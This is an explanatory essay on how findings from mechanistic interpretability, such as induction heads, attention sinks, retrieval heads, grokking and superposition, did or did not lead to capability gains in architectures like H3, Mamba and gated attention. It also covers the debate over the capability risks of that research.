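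H3's shift does the same job as the first head in the induction circuit. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch a two-layer attention model that solves associative recall. They describe it as "inspired by" the construction of Olsson and colleagues and note that its first layer approximates a shift matrix. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation in a related work section. The shift also resembles the mixed keys in the experiment by Olsson and colleagues, since both let the model match a position by the token before it. But Fu and colleagues explain the shift by the recall tests, so this is only a resemblance.

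Other parts of H3 have different origins. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute, and they credit associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural networks with fast-changing weights. They also wrote a faster algorithm, unrelated to induction heads, for running state-space models on graphics processors, and they call it critical for training models with billions of parameters.

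### What H3 gained

Before H3, the better of the two state-space models, Gated State Spaces, was 3.4 points of perplexity behind the transformer. H3 reduced the gap to 0.4. The recall tests only partly predicted performance on real text, where Gated State Spaces did slightly better than S4D despite doing worse on both tests.

Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest. Its perplexity was 19.6, one point better than the transformer's. A hybrid that instead used Gated State Spaces, which had failed the recall tests, reached 19.8. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces was therefore only 0.2 points in the hybrids, compared with 3.0 points without attention. The two attention layers can presumably do most of the recall that H3 was designed for, so the part of the design that came from induction heads seems to add little in a hybrid, at least at this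 size.

The hybrid also did well in larger models. With 2.7 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. H3 without attention did much worse on language-understanding tests. At 125 million parameters, it averaged 40.4 per cent on a standard set, against 53.9 for the hybrid and 50.8 for GPT-Neo.

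The saving in computation grows with the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, n² is a million and n log₂ n is about 10,000, a ratio of 100. For 100,000 tokens, the ratio is about 6,000. Real speed-ups are much smaller, because these figures leave out hardware efficiency and the work that both designs do at each token. The gain is mainly less computation, which could also let developers build models that handle texts too long for ordinary attention.

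### Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues built on H3 and made the tests harder. Hyena alternates multiplications like those in H3 with long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the earlier inputs. The computation it requires also grows with n log n. The team used recall and similar tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to identify properties of attention worth copying. These included computation that depends on the input and the ability of any two positions to interact, however far apart.

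On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent and H3 scored 0.6 per cent. A transformer scored 32.4 per cent on 30,000 tokens and did not fit in memory at 131,000. Attention can in principle solve this task at any length, so the transformer's low score probably reflects how hard the solution is to learn. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

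On ordinary text, Hyena roughly matched a transformer with 355 million parameters with about 20 per cent less training computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but had no speed advantage on short texts. Poli and colleagues also found that, at a fixed text length, the ranking of architectures on their artificial tasks agreed with the ranking on the Pile. If that holds more widely, a developer can reject a poor design after testing a tiny model on such tasks. The recall tests would then also speed up work on architectures otherwise unrelated to interpretability.

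Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used the induction head task to find a different weakness. In earlier state-space models F and G are the same for every token, so the model cannot decide to store one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, with a single number as the state, the update becomes

sᵢ = e^(−Δ)·sᵢ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ))·uᵢ

where the model computes Δ from the token. If Δ = 0.01, the state keeps 99 per cent of its old value and takes in 1 per cent of the new input. If Δ = 5, it keeps less than 1 per cent and is almost entirely replaced by the new input. Mamba can therefore skip irrelevant tokens and store the one that follows the marker.

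This change rules out the Fourier method, so Gu and Dao wrote a new algorithm that uses the processor's fast memory efficiently. They report that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Mamba also solved the induction head task on texts of more than a million tokens.

Mamba's link to interpretability is also explicit. Gu and Dao motivate their change with two artificial tasks, an induction heads task, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues, and a copying task in which the relevant tokens appear at irregular intervals. They also built Mamba's basic block partly from H3's. But they might have found the same solution without the work on induction heads. The copying task is adapted from an older one and exposes the same weakness as the induction heads task. Gu and Dao also connect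 Δ to the gates in older recurrent networks and note that earlier researchers had already tried letting Δ vary.

### The dispute between Wache and Chan

In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Wache took H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Wache argued that understanding systems better had led to a gain in capability, as critics of open publication had predicted, but did not expect H3 or Hyena to become the leading architecture or to bring advanced AI much closer.

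Wache relied on statements by the architectures' designers, including a line thanking interpretability researchers that the post attributes to the Hyena paper. The acknowledgements in the paper's April 2023 version contain no such line. The paper's account of how the recall tasks shaped the design is better evidence anyway, because it describes how the designers used the research.

Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's view much in either direction, because as far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew larger. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods given more computation tend to overtake methods that build in human ideas. Participants named a few exceptions, such as attention and the skip connections that add each layer's output to its input.

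Mamba led Chan to revise part of this. In March 2024 he called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has concrete effects on capability. He also thought it had become substantially harder to argue, as he had earlier, that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve leading models. But he still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before, and Gu and Dao did not use Olsson and colleagues' induction measurements. One person who replied to him said they could imagine state-space models reaching the same point without any interpretability research.

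The history of associative recall supports this doubt. The task had existed since 2016, and the older state-space models failed both it and the induction head task, so researchers could have discovered the weakness without knowing about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues gave them a mechanism to imitate and a reason to think the weakness mattered for language. That may have saved the designers some time, but we can't tell how much from these papers.

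### Recall tests and hybrid models since 2024

Researchers who design state-space models still use the induction head task. *Geometric SSM* (2025) credits it to the H3 and Mamba papers and makes it harder by replacing the single marker with a sequence of tokens. Mamba's selection mechanism depends only on the current token, so it has no memory of its own for recognising such a sequence. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses a similar version, in which both the marker and the answer can be several tokens long. Interpretability has therefore had a well-documented influence on how these researchers test their designs, but results on a small artificial test are weak evidence of how large models will perform.

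A state-space model that passes the induction head test can still be worse than attention at recall. The test requires only one stored answer, however long the text. Copying a long text exactly is much harder for a model with a fixed-size state. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so reproducing 100,000 of them requires about 1.6 million bits. Once the text contains more information than the state can hold, the model loses some of it. Attention avoids this limit by keeping the keys and values of every earlier token, but this takes more memory and computation.

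This is a good reason to build hybrids, and several companies have built them at a larger scale than the H3 and Mamba papers did. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both released in 2025, combine a few attention layers with many layers of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also released in 2025, combines attention with a form of linear attention. Chan's original claim that such gains had not persisted with scale no longer holds for this family of architectures as a whole.

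It is harder to say how much these models owe to induction heads. The Mamba-2 layers in Nemotron-H and Granite 4.0 descend from Mamba, whose designers used the induction head task and part of H3. But a company can adopt a layer without caring about the test that helped produce it. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post on Tri Dao's website, says that most architectures have switched from the first Mamba to Mamba-2 because it trains faster. Mamba-2 simplified the state-space mechanism and trained two to eight times as fast. This suggests that it was adopted more widely because of better engineering rather than better recall.

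Hybrids of attention and state-space layers existed before H3, since Fu and colleagues compared their model with an earlier hybrid that used Gated State Spaces. A model that combines attention with state-space or linear-attention layers was therefore not necessarily influenced by H3. If a developer said they chose the layers, or the proportion of attention, because of results on recall tests, that would be better evidence than a similar design.

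OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their most capable commercial models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these models contain layers descended from H3 or Mamba. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm or refute Chan's claim about state-of-the-art models.

The case fits the 2023 ranking, which put general insights about networks above routine circuit findings. Olsson and colleagues described a circuit that appears in transformers of many sizes and linked it to an ability that nearly every user relies on, so the finding was useful to people designing other architectures. They had studied the circuit partly for safety, because abilities that appear suddenly in training could include dangerous ones. But getting from the circuit to a more efficient model took many more steps, most of them by other researchers. One person who replied to Chan thought interpretability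 had helped capabilities more directly in other cases, such as work on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little information.

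## Attention sinks and retrieval heads in cheaper and more stable models

Research on attention sinks has influenced released models more directly than research on induction heads, and developers have documented more of the steps. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. In many language models, it is the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Developers have used research on sinks to run long conversations with fewer computing resources and make training more stable. A related finding about retrieval heads, which fetch facts from earlier in a long text, lets a system store less while the model runs.

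### Why sinks arise

A function called softmax turns a head's relevance score for each token, sⱼ, into a weight:

weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it has to attend to some tokens even when none are relevant. For example, if there are only two tokens, both irrelevant and both with a score of 0, each gets a weight of e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.5, and the head passes on an equal mix of the two.

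If we add a third token with a score of 2, it gets 0.79 of the weight, since e² ≈ 7.39, and the two irrelevant tokens get 1/9.39 ≈ 0.11 each. If the third token carries almost no information, the head now adds very little to the residual stream. The head can still retrieve information, because a relevant token with a score of 6 would take about 98 per cent of the weight (e⁶ ≈ 403).

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They think the first token usually becomes the sink because every later token can attend to it, which makes it the easiest token to train for this role.

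### StreamingLLM

The KV cache stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them, but it grows with the length of the text. An obvious way to limit the cache is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens.

Xiao and colleagues found that models break down as soon as the first few tokens leave the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. The breakdown occurs because removing the sink increases the weight on irrelevant tokens in most layers at once. In the example above, the weight on each irrelevant token rises from 0.11 to 0.5.

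The model mostly needed something at the start of the text to attend to, and the content of those tokens mattered little. When the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60.

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones, and it works on existing models without further training. In tests on four model families (Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia), perplexity stayed stable over more than 4 million tokens of books. StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other method the researchers found acceptable, which rebuilds the whole window for every new token. Rebuilding a window of L tokens takes roughly L² comparisons per new token, while StreamingLLM takes roughly L.

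StreamingLLM makes a model cheaper to run and more reliable, but it doesn't give it a longer memory. The model can't use a fact that has left the window, and in the team's question-answering test the answer always appeared 20 lines before the question. The size of the gain also depends on the model. Without the first tokens, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from under 10 to more than 3,000, but Falcon-7B's rose only from about 12 to 18.

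Xiao and colleagues also tried giving models a sink on purpose. They trained small models with 160 million parameters, one of which had an extra learnable token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the extra token to stay stable, while an ordinary one did best with at least two of its first tokens. They also trained a model using Evan Miller's earlier proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and no content. That model still relied partly on its first tokens.

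Other companies adopted StreamingLLM quickly. Intel added it to its software for running models in October 2023, Hugging Face in December, and NVIDIA in January 2024, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by StreamingLLM's lead author.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that attention sinks have a counterpart in the residual stream, a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence were this large. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. These massive activations appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and attention concentrated on the same tokens from the next layer on.

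Sun and colleagues then set the four massive values to zero in one layer. This destroyed the model's ability to predict text, and its average score on five tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero had no effect. But when they replaced the four values with their averages over many texts, the average score stayed at 69 per cent. The model therefore depends on these values being large but not on their small variations. They act as constants stored in tokens with little meaning of their own.

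If models need such constants, designers can build them in. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learnable key and value in every head. The massive activations disappeared, but the model performed no better than an ordinary one.

This research could help with quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values. If these must cover the range from −2,600 to 2,600 in equal steps, each step is about 20, and an activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Engineers can work around this, for example by treating the largest values separately, but a model without such values is easier to compress. Sun and colleagues hoped their findings would help research on compression. The MIT HAN Lab account describes a later method, CushionCache, which reduces these extreme values by adding purpose-made sink tokens at the start of the text.

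### Gated attention

Another way to let a head do nothing is to turn down its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at a much larger scale. The team, led from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants of attention. In the best one, a gate multiplies the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = output ⊙ σ(W·x)

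Here x is the activation at the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a head's output is (4, −2) and both gate values are 0.05, the rest of the model receives (0.2, −0.1). The softmax weights still sum to one, but the head can now keep its output near zero without a sink.

Most of the comparisons used a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Scores rose from 58.8 to 60.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9 to 55.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gate adds about 200 million parameters. Using the same number for extra attention heads instead reduced perplexity only to 5.95 and did not improve the MMLU score, so the added parameters alone do not fully explain the gains. A simpler gate,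 with one number per head and under 2 million extra parameters, did nearly as well as the full gate.

The gains were smaller after longer training. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13 and the MMLU score rose by half a point.

The effect on training stability may matter more to developers. The gate almost eliminated sudden jumps in the loss. In one experiment with a high learning rate, which makes training faster but riskier, the ordinary model failed to train. The gated model trained normally and performed better than the ordinary model did at a lower rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors. The 16-bit format they trained in stores numbers near 94 in steps of 0.5, but numbers near 1,000 in steps of 4 or 8, so small changes to the larger numbers can be lost.

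The gate also helped with texts longer than those in training. The gated and ordinary models scored almost equally on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the team extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

It is tempting to credit all this to the removal of sinks. The team's measurements on the 15-billion-parameter model allow a check:

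| Change to attention | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.76 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Same gate, never below 0.5 | 5.90 | 45.1% | 892 |
| Gate on the values, before attention mixes them | 5.82 | 29.7% | 125 |

A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before. This version still produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so the ability to switch heads off explains at most the rest. Qiu and colleagues attribute this version's gain to the wider range of functions a head can compute with a gate between its last two steps. Both steps are linear, so without the gate they can do no more together than one restricted linear step.

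Attention sinks do not seem to have inspired the design either. Qiu and colleagues start from the use of gates in neural networks since the recurrent networks of the 1990s, and ask what gates contribute to attention. They drew on the research on sinks for something to measure and for part of their explanation. They cite Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads only for the general point that different heads do different things.

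### Released models with sinks or gates

OpenAI's two open-weight models from August 2025 have a sink built in. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in the denominator of each head's softmax, which lets the head pay no attention to any token:

weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

If b = 2, two tokens with scores of 0 again get 0.11 each, but the remaining 0.79 goes to no token at all.

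In these models, every other attention layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens, to save computation. The first token soon falls outside this window and can't serve as a sink, much as in the caches that Xiao and colleagues found to fail. A built-in sink is always available, which is presumably one reason to include it, though the only reason given in the card is that it lets heads ignore every token.

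The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives better evidence that the sink helps. It describes a Xiaomi model that uses the gpt-oss sink design and mixes layers that see only a short window of text with layers that see the whole text. Earlier developers had found that very short windows, or too many layers with them, could make a model substantially worse. The report describes a dramatic improvement from the learned sink, with results that match or beat those of a model in which every layer sees the whole text. If this holds generally, the sink lets developers use short windows to save a lot of computation and memory without reducing quality.

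Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate in one of every four layers, according to its model card, and the published abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* confirms that the model uses the team's most effective version of the gate. Raschka's guide, *Gated Attention*, also lists Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5 as using it. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, says the company chose the gate to make up for the restricted linear step. It separately mentions that the gate helps eliminate sinks and massive activations and keeps the numbers in the model stable. Qwen3-Next matched the older Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost, but the two models differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the saving comes from the gate.

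It is well established that released models use sinks, but how much the 2023 paper influenced them is less certain. The MIT HAN Lab account says that OpenAI's model card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card says only that the learned number is "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", and cites a source for each. "Off-by-one attention" is Miller's proposal, and OpenAI's formula is closer to it than to an extra token, since the two formulas are identical when b = 0. Miller's proposal came before StreamingLLM and was motivated by concern about extreme values in quantisation. Another group also published a gate for the same purpose in 2023, on smaller models. Several engineers were working on the same defect in softmax at about the same time, so one of them would probably have found a fix without StreamingLLM.

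### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM treats all heads alike, but some heads depend on old text more than others. Retrieval heads copy facts from anywhere in a long input. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) looked for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence, the needle, among many irrelevant passages and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. A head counts as retrieving a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. A head that retrieves six of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.6.

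The paper reports that versions of a model trained further, for longer texts or for chat, use the same retrieval heads as the original, so a developer could identify them once and reuse the list. The paper also uses retrieval heads to explain why some ways of shrinking the KV cache make a model lose facts, and recommends that future methods take these heads into account.

*DuoAttention* (2024) keeps two caches in each layer. The cache for retrieval heads stores the keys and values of the whole text, while the cache for all other heads stores only those of the sink tokens and the most recent tokens, as in StreamingLLM. According to *PRISM* (2026), the method classifies about a quarter of the heads as retrieval heads in models where each head has its own keys and values, and about half in models where groups of heads share them.

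These shares determine how much memory the method can save. Take a model with 1,000 heads and a text of 100,000 tokens. A full cache holds 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million entries, one for each head and token. If 250 heads keep everything and the other 750 keep 260 tokens each, the total is

250 × 100,000 + 750 × 260 ≈ 25.2 million

which is about a quarter as much. If half the heads keep everything, the cache shrinks only by half. The model's weights take up the same memory as before, so the saving for the whole system is smaller. The developer chooses the threshold that separates the two groups. A stricter one saves more memory but increases the risk that a head loses a fact the model needs.

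*RazorAttention* (2024) relies more on interpretability to select its heads. It feeds the model a string of random tokens repeated four times, much as Olsson and colleagues did to find induction heads. It then keeps the full cache for the 14 per cent of heads that behave most like induction heads and for another 1 per cent that attend to earlier copies of the current token. This makes the cache 3.125 times smaller on long texts, which implies that the other heads still keep about a fifth of their entries (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32, and 1/0.32 = 3.125).

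So far these are savings in memory, which let the same hardware handle longer texts or more users. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) instead tries to make models better at handling long texts by optimising the heads themselves, starting from the retrieval score from the needle test.

### Interpretability or engineering

How much of this should count against mechanistic interpretability depends on how broadly the field is defined. If it includes any study of how a trained network computes its outputs by examining and altering its parts, then the work of Sun and colleagues clearly belongs, and that of Xiao and colleagues belongs at least partly. Xiao and colleagues looked at attention across layers and heads, removed or replaced tokens to see which ones mattered, and used the results to explain a failure.

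StreamingLLM came out of an engineering problem. Its lead author recalls that during an internship at Meta in 2023, he was asked to make a model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. He examined the model's internals because the obvious method had failed, not because he wanted to describe a circuit, and his account doesn't mention safety.

The research on retrieval heads is easier to classify as mechanistic interpretability. The 2024 paper presents its finding as a step forward for the field, and *RazorAttention* picks heads using a kind of test that interpretability researchers had used before. *DuoAttention* is a mixed case. According to *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026), it attaches a trainable number to each head and uses optimisation to determine which heads matter. This relies on the idea that heads specialise, but does not require knowing what any particular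 head does.

A broad definition of interpretability makes the field look riskier, because it would then have contributed to models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Chan's 2023 claim that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted would also be hard to maintain. The field looks much less risky if the definition covers only people who see themselves as interpretability researchers. But this narrow definition could make interpretability look harmless whatever it discovers, if useful findings are reclassified as engineering once someone has used them.

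This type of finding can make models cheaper or more stable, as it did with attention sinks, regardless of who made it. But more caution among safety researchers very probably would not have prevented that gain. Miller and the Meta intern were solving practical problems, and people with such problems will look inside their models whether or not an interpretability community exists. The field bears more responsibility for retrieval heads, because the engineering method followed the interpretability work and borrowed from it.

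The two communities also read each other's work. In 2019, researchers studying BERT, an older language model, reported that its heads put much of their attention on punctuation and separators, apparently as a way of doing nothing. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 Alignment Forum post reporting that the first token's activations in GPT-2 grow much faster than those of other tokens.

Attention sinks are also evidence against Bushnaq's view that interpretability has to explain networks well before it can improve them. StreamingLLM relied only on the finding that the first few tokens must stay in the cache, and researchers still disagree about why. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) rejects the softmax explanation and traces sinks to a single layer, where the first token's activation suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026)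 gives a similar account, in which the rescaling step before attention turns the massive activations into an almost constant key that some heads preferentially attend to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds three interacting parts in that model and shows that disrupting any one weakens, removes or moves the sink.

Other results don't fit the view that massive activations cause sinks. In the table above, the gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left a strong sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another change to training with the same effect. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the massive activations but reduced the sink by only 17 per cent, a reduction within the normal variation between training runs.

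It is not even clear that removing sinks helps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that moderately weakening the sink improved performance but removing it completely made models worse, whereas Qiu and colleagues' best model has almost no sink. Their gated models may do well without one because they learned another way to silence a head during training.

The safety benefit of this work is mostly speculative. Sun and colleagues point out that attention maps are hard to interpret when most of the attention goes to a few fixed tokens, and that built-in biases might make the maps easier to read, but they did not test this. Researchers have measured the savings in memory and computation, and developers already use them.

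## Grokking and superposition: findings from small models

Hobbhahn and Chan thought the most general findings carried the most capability risk, which should make small-model theory one of the riskiest areas. Two results from this area worried people in 2023. One explains grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. The other explains how superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions. Neither has had as much documented influence on released models as the narrower finding of attention sinks.

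### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs reached nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

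Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds:

1. It turns each number into an angle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. If the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 360°/113 ≈ 3.19°, so 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°.
2. It adds the angles using the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and a similar rule for the sine. The total is 382.3°, which is the same position as 22.3°.
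3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w converts numbers into angles. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. Here that is 7, which is at 22.3°.

With one circle, some wrong answer always scores about 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, so the network adds up the scores from five circles. Each step on these circles is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large as in the example. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

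The team tested this account by removing everything from the network's output except the components at these five frequencies. The loss fell by 70 per cent, so the removed parts were mostly noise. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse.

The sudden improvement on new pairs followed a gradual change inside the network. The network memorised the examples in the first 1,400 passes, then built the addition circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute much of this to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint. When they had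 enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

### Why Nanda expected little gain in capability

In a 2023 exchange, another researcher told Nanda that this work might make models more capable in the long run, because if it helped people understand why networks sometimes generalise quickly, others might use that to train models to learn faster.

Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it was very specific to toy models and puzzles about deep learning, and far from the most advanced systems. If it did improve capabilities, he expected it to do so indirectly, such as by improving the general science of deep learning or bringing more people into the field. He thought the work's minor to moderate benefits for alignment strongly outweighed this risk. The other researcher agreed that it helped alignment much more than capability.

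The addition algorithm supports Nanda's view. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition, so a developer can't use them to improve a chatbot. Nanda and colleagues also needed to know the final algorithm before they could track how it formed, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the sines and cosines emerge during training, but it still studies two-layer networks.

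The work's findings about training are more general. If large models also generalise later than they could, shortening the delay would make them cheaper to train.

### Grokfast and later attempts to shorten the delay

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, tried to shorten the delay directly. At each training step, a computer calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Lee and colleagues assumed that rapid changes in the gradients lead to memorisation and slow ones to generalisation. They therefore strengthened the slow part by adding an average of recent gradients to the current one:

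new gradient = g + λ × (average of the last 100 gradients)

With λ = 5, the best setting reported, adding λ times the average gradient turns a steady gradient of 0.1 into 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6. A gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 averages 0, so nothing is added to it.

The Grokfast paper tested its method on a two-layer transformer that multiplies numbers modulo 97. With ordinary training, the network took 39,890 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new problems. Grokfast reduced this to 2,940 steps, and Grokfast with weight decay to about 790, roughly a fiftieth of the original number. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so the network reached that accuracy about 20 times faster. A second version needs much less memory because it keeps a running average of the gradients instead of storing 100 of them.

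Lee and colleagues also reported that small networks learned faster on handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews. On the digits, the delay shrank by a factor of 22 and final accuracy rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. But ordinary tasks like these show grokking only under special conditions. The network for film reviews, for example, had to start with unusually large weights. Part of the speedup may therefore come from fixing a problem the experimenters created.

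The fiftyfold figure also depends on the baseline, which had no weight decay. *A simple method for accelerating grokking*, a LessWrong post, reports an informal test in which an ordinary network with weight decay needed only about 2,000 steps. Compared with that, Grokfast's 790 steps would be a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though the two set-ups may differ. Lee and colleagues tried their chosen amount of weight decay without Grokfast, but it made training unstable. The post also tests a simpler method, which lets the network memorise the data and then penalises large weights. This method beat a tuned Grokfast on addition and subtraction and tied with it on multiplication, while Grokfast failed on division. However, the simpler method was unstable after the network had generalised, and the post's author worried about having missed something.

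Later work still uses small tasks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) introduces GrokAlign, which shortened the delay more than Grokfast did on problems such as modular addition and digit recognition. *NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a second network to transform the gradients. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tests Grokfast combined with another way of speeding up grokking. None of the ten runs generalised at Grokfast's standard strength, and the five that did at a lower strength were no faster than without Grokfast.

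No one seems to have published a test of Grokfast in a large language model. The gain could be small, because these models train on huge amounts of text with little repetition and so have less opportunity to memorise everything before they generalise. Something like grokking may still occur, though. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) sorted grammar tests by whether the key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of the training text. For five kinds of grammar rule, they found that the model generalised only after a delay to phrases that had not appeared there. This is a reason to try methods like Grokfast on language models, but it doesn't show that they would save computation.

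Even if Grokfast worked in large models, it would be hard to credit interpretability with much of the gain. Lee and colleagues cite the work on modular addition for the idea that models learn general patterns slowly, but they say their method came from treating training as a signal with fast and slow parts. They didn't need to know that the model uses sines and cosines to do modular addition. Power and colleagues had also discovered grokking before anyone explained it.

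### How features share dimensions

Superposition is a better test of the 2023 ranking, because it may occur in every large model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

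In the simplest case, the network has two features but only one dimension. It can give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with b = 0:

| Input | Stored number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they partly cancel, and the network loses the second one completely. Without ReLU, the scheme would fail even for single features, because the first input would produce (0.8, −0.8).

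Whether it is worthwhile for two features to share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. Suppose that each occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, and that the network fails when both occur. Both occur in 0.01 per cent of inputs and at least one occurs in 1.99 per cent, so the network fails on only about 1 in 200 of the inputs that contain a feature. If each occurs half the time, it fails on a third of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the general point that the chance of two features colliding falls with the square of their frequency, so rare features can share dimensions with few errors.

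Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative b can push these false readings below zero, where ReLU removes them, but it also lowers the true reading.

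Large networks have far more room for superposition, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. But they thought it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

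### The prediction of a tenfold saving

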